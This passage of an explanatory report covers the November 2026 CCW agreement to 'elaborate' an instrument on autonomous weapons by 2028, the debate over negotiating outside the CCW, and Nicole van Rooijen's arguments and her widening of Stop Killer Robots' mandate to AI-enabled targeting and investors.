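6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This wording replaced "protocol" with "instrument", so the result might not be a treaty. It also omitted "prohibitions and restrictions", so the instrument might not forbid anything. It kept "by consensus", which meant any state could still block the result at the end.

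The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, which does not explain why Moscow had ruled them out. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, much as it had preferred a code of conduct in 2021. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed both countries' resistance to a wish for "a freer hand" in developing such weapons, though neither government gave that reason.

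Stanciuc reported that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving without an agreement. Under the consensus rule, they had faced the same choice between a weaker text and none in 2021, and this time they accepted the weaker text.

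Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and van Rooijen warned that delay put civilians at risk.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Some campaigners now want to negotiate elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote "We must take the issue elsewhere" in the headline of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

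The campaign has two disarmament precedents for negotiating a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1996 CCW members agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, which opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway began a similar effort on cluster munitions, the Oslo Process, after the CCW failed to open negotiations on a ban in 2006, and governments adopted the resulting treaty in 2008. In both cases the countries that wanted a ban could finish the text without the consent of those that did not.

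The General Assembly could also vote to start negotiations, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty had 74 member states by October 2025, but no country with nuclear weapons had joined.

The main objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that China, Russia and the United States would probably not join it. They never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. A treaty could gain 100 members and still bind few of the states building autonomous weapons. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, the General Assembly discussed the landmine treaty amid reports that several countries intended to withdraw.

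Supporters of a separate treaty can answer that a ban may stigmatise a weapon, making it harder to buy, sell or use even for states that do not join. Stigmatising autonomous weapons would be more difficult than stigmatising landmines, because investigators can identify a mine after it explodes, but the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person or its software chose the target. However, some states that want rules have a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots noted of the group behind Brazil's statement, and a treaty would bind those that joined.

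Staying in the CCW also has drawbacks. The military powers take part in its talks, but 13 years of discussion have not produced a binding commitment from them. The new mandate lasts until 2028, and the coalition says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. In its August paper, the coalition did not choose between forums, arguing that where negotiations took place mattered less than starting them.

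No group of states had launched a separate process by 24 November 2026. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the pro-treaty states were increasingly prepared to launch one. He expected their decision to depend on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028 and, if it produced nothing, on whether they had the political will to act.

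## What has Nicole van Rooijen argued and changed since January 2025?

Van Rooijen came to the coalition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where she worked on protecting civilians in war. According to her staff biography at Stop Killer Robots, she worked in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan before moving to Geneva. Her last post was Head of Protection for Asia-Pacific. In that field, "protection" largely means pressing armies and armed groups to obey international humanitarian law. She has master's degrees in international politics and human geography.

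The announcement of her appointment said she had spent "over a decade" at the ICRC. In *Real Stories*, an interview on the Stop Killer Robots website, she said "over 15 years", which is consistent with the announcement.

Wareham and Moyes had worked for organisations that campaign on weapons, whereas van Rooijen came from a humanitarian agency. Policy changed less than background did, because the ICRC had since 2021 opposed the use of autonomous weapons against people.

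### Her case for a treaty

Van Rooijen makes moral, legal and humanitarian arguments for a treaty, often together. They need to be considered separately, because an answer to one may not answer the others.

Van Rooijen argues that autonomous weapons "cross such a fundamental ethical line" that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would be "the end of our humanity". Her argument resembles the appeal to human dignity that Rosert and Sauer recommended to campaigners. Closer To Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* calls this appeal the "dignity-argument".

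An opponent can object that older weapons protect the victim's dignity no better. A gun crew firing at map coordinates never considers the individuals who will die, and it is hard to see what the dead gain from a human having fired. If a machine would kill fewer bystanders, refusing to use it means more of them die. Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* grants that machines might become as reliable as people but answers that their decisions would lack "a moral accounting". A gunner can hesitate, refuse or feel guilt, but so can the person who switches on an autonomous weapon. Sapir's objection is therefore strongest against weapons that someone leaves running for a long time over a wide area.

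The legal argument concerns responsibility. In an interview with Lennon (2025), in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, van Rooijen asked, "Who is accountable? Is it the manufacturer?" and then suggested the programmer as another possibility. She had gone through the reasoning a month earlier in a speech at the UN in New York, *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report on Autonomous Weapons* (2025), in which she presented 29 submissions from the Red Cross, regional bodies, campaigners, scientists and industry. Campaigners had argued that an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot prevent an unlawful attack, and so could not be held accountable for failing to prevent it.

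Governments that oppose a treaty reply that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions calls for states to review new weapons. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit may be at fault for that decision alone. The *Sapir* article also treats legal responsibility as a solvable problem, even though it opposes autonomous weapons. The gap in accountability may therefore be narrower than van Rooijen's questions imply.

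The general rules specify which results a commander must avoid, but not how long an autonomous weapon may run or how large an area it may search. A treaty could still add that detail. Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds' *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a leaflet written with an Italian fund manager, gives examples of systems to forbid, including those whose location or running time nobody can limit and those that could switch to a new type of target during a mission without human approval. A commander could follow such rules and a court could apply them. In her New York speech, van Rooijen accepted that voluntary norms "could be useful interim steps" but said they were not enough.

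Van Rooijen told UN News, in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), that governments were converging on a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons systems and regulate others, and called this a "huge improvement". According to the same article, states had not yet settled what exactly counts as an autonomous weapons system or how to put meaningful human control into law, which they must do to write those rules.

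Her humanitarian argument draws on her field experience. In the *Real Stories* interview, she said civilians suffer most from wars that are easy to start and hard to end. In her message for the 2025 annual report, she wrote that the lack of rules on autonomous weapons and on AI in the use of force was already contributing to "significant harm to civilians" and to the destruction of services such as healthcare. She has also warned that these systems are becoming cheaper to develop, which could allow armed groups as well as states to obtain them.

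The main objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. Lennon summarises the argument that soldiers misjudge, tire and act on emotion, while machines keep getting better at identifying threats. If machines did make fewer fatal mistakes, a ban would lead to the deaths of some people it was meant to protect. Wareham replied in the same article that a machine could easily mistake a wheelchair for a weapon.

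Battlefield evidence cannot yet settle this. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, but according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed any use in battle by late August 2026. Lennon reported that drones operated remotely by the Russian military had killed more than 150 civilians in the Kherson region of Ukraine, in attacks that a UN-appointed investigation called crimes against humanity. Human control does not protect civilians from soldiers who intend to kill them, and neither would autonomy, since the same commanders could set a machine to attack the same people.

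### From autonomous weapons to "the automation of harm"

Some of the harm van Rooijen describes therefore comes from technology that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Under her leadership, the coalition has widened its scope to include this technology. In her annual report message, she wrote that the coalition's initial focus was "solely on autonomous weapons systems", and that its mandate now extended to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors".

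A decision-support system analyses data and suggests actions, such as striking a particular target, which a person then accepts or rejects. That final human decision keeps it outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, sent in 2025 for a UN report on military AI, gives two reasons for including it anyway. An army could connect the software to a weapon that attacks every target it suggests, which would make the combination autonomous. And if people approve targets without properly checking them, the result is close to an autonomous attack. The coalition pointed to reports that Israeli forces in Gaza had approved vast numbers of AI-suggested targets quickly and with minimal review.

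The second reason is stronger because it exposes a loophole. If a treaty covered only weapons that act without approval, an army could comply by having an officer press an approval button every few seconds. A strict definition of meaningful human control might close the loophole, but the coalition does not want to rely on one treaty. It told the UN that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough" and asked states to consider further legal instruments on AI in the use of force.

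The wider scope showed as early as February 2025, a month after van Rooijen arrived, when Stop Killer Robots criticised Google's parent company, Alphabet, for dropping its pledge not to use AI for weapons. In late 2025 the coalition started a Substack newsletter, where it published an interview about the reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza. In February 2026 it sent campaigners to an intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. It dismissed the guidelines it expected from the summit as unenforceable and demanded laws (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy, added that battlefield technologies often pass to police and border forces.

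"Solely" exaggerates the contrast with the past. The 2021 messaging already covered welfare software and facial recognition, and by December 2024 the coalition was warning on its website about biased data "in conflict, in border control, in policing and more" (Stop Killer Robots, *A global push*). But before van Rooijen, the campaign mostly used these subjects to explain why killer robots mattered. Now it also asks governments to regulate some of these other technologies in their own right.

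The 2025 annual report presents a "new mission statement" that combines the call for a treaty with support for "legal and other norms" against automated harm. The identical text appears in the earlier Stop Killer Robots report for the year to March 2025, published that June, so the wording may date from van Rooijen's first months or from before she joined. She is not solely responsible for the wider mandate. She described it as the coalition's strategic decision, and the Steering Committee has the final say.

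### The "pipeline of harm"

Van Rooijen's name for the idea behind the wider mandate is the "pipeline of harm". She described autonomous weapons as the endpoint of a process that begins in civilian life. Her message and the coalition's UN submission together give these steps:

1. A company or government collects personal data without people's informed consent.
2. Someone misuses the data to control people.
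3. Someone feeds the data into algorithms.
4. The algorithms pick out individuals as targets.
5. A person approves the attack, or an autonomous weapon carries it out without further approval.

In a hypothetical case, a phone app records where its users go, and a data broker sells the records to a security service, which uses them to watch a neighbourhood. In wartime, military software detects that one phone regularly goes to the same house as a known fighter. It puts the phone's owner on a list of suspects, and a drone attacks him.

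The pipeline image adds a sequence to the campaign's 2021 argument. In 2021 the campaign placed a refused loan and a lethal attack on one scale of severity, which implied only that they have something in common. A pipeline implies that one leads to the other because data or software passes between them. Van Rooijen calls the links between civilian and military AI "undeniable", but in her message she does not trace any data from collection to an attack. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* is similarly cautious about what has already happened, warning that anyone's personal data "could end up training a lethal algorithm". Campaigners would need documented cases to prove that one leads to the other.

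The pipeline also describes decision-support systems better than it describes many autonomous weapons. A weapon that detects a tank by its heat or shape doesn't need phone records. Consent is also an awkward test in war, because armies gather intelligence about their enemies without asking, and an unlawful attack would still be unlawful if the victim had volunteered the data. The pipeline is more useful as a guide to where governments could intervene. For example, privacy law could stop the data from reaching a security service even if states haven't agreed on a weapons treaty.

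### Why the campaign went to investors

Van Rooijen wants to reach investors because they finance companies throughout this process. She wrote that they directly or indirectly enable "the weaponization of data and the automation of harm", and that many of them needed to know that there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons systems and no agreed definition of them. She also hoped that work outside the UN would put pressure on the talks inside it.

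In September 2025 the coalition launched an investor statement with Etica Funds, which sells only ethical investment funds. Investors who sign it ask governments to start negotiating a treaty that would ensure human control over the use of force and ban machines that target people. They do not commit to selling any shares.

By 27 October, 21 institutions had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons launched at ICCR Conference in New York*. They included the Norwegian firm Storebrand Asset Management, Italy's Banca Etica and a congregation of Catholic sisters. Four of the 21 were the Swiss Ethos Foundation, its investor pool and two clients of its engagement service. The coalition put the signatories' combined assets at more than $157 billion, but that figure covers everything they manage or advise on and does not show how much they have invested in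 military technology.

Triodos Bank, a later signatory, argued for a treaty on the grounds that investors may unknowingly back companies that supply autonomous weapons, since the same chips, robots and software go into consumer products and weapons. Agreed definitions would make such companies easier to identify. Signing did not require Triodos to change its portfolio, however, because it already excluded all weapons from its investments. The statement will be a better measure of opinion in finance if investors who hold shares in arms or defence technology companies also sign it.

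### A wide mandate for a small staff

The coalition has taken on these subjects with only five employees. Its staff page, *Our team*, from some time after August 2025, also lists two researchers and a sixth employee, Isabelle Jones, then head of government relations. The coalition had to look for her successor in the year of the Review Conference, and in November it was also advertising for a head of communications and fundraising.

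The coalition's first Swiss accounts show a surplus, so money was not the immediate obstacle. They also show CHF 111,000 for media and communications and CHF 53,000 for research and monitoring. The campaign will probably need to spend more on research if it wants to prove a connection between civilian data and military attacks.

Van Rooijen's answer is to share the work. She wrote that the coalition "does not seek to be the expert at every stage" of the pipeline. Its members include specialists in surveillance and human rights, such as Privacy International. Sharing is sensible for research but harder for diplomacy, because each additional summit or UN process on military AI needs people who know the governments involved, and the secretariat has few such people.

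On balance, the wider scope is worth the risk as long as the treaty comes first. The best-documented concerns about military AI involve systems that a narrow campaign would have to ignore, and an army could exploit the boundary between those systems and autonomous weapons. Van Rooijen says a treaty on autonomous weapons remains the primary objective. A second treaty campaign on decision-support systems at the same time would be much harder to justify with five employees.

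### Her response to the November 2026 conference

Before the conference, van Rooijen had become more hopeful about the treaty. In June 2025 she told Lennon that states were "not anywhere close to negotiating a text", although she found the draft under discussion in Geneva promising. In her annual report message she wrote that a majority of states were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, though this became true only in 2026. She urged governments to reject a future in which "hegemonic powers dictate terms".

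When the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, van Rooijen said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", and that delaying a binding instrument put civilians and humanity at risk. By mentioning the targeting cycle, she brought the wider mandate into her response to a decision about autonomous weapons. Løvold also quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who blamed the consensus rule. In the remark Løvold quoted, van Rooijen did not criticise the rule or call for talks outside the CCW.

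The coalition had left that option open in August. If some governments refused to join negotiations, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". It did not say how long willing governments should wait. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, the newest item on its news page was still about the General Assembly vote in October, and the page listed no plan for the two years to 2028.
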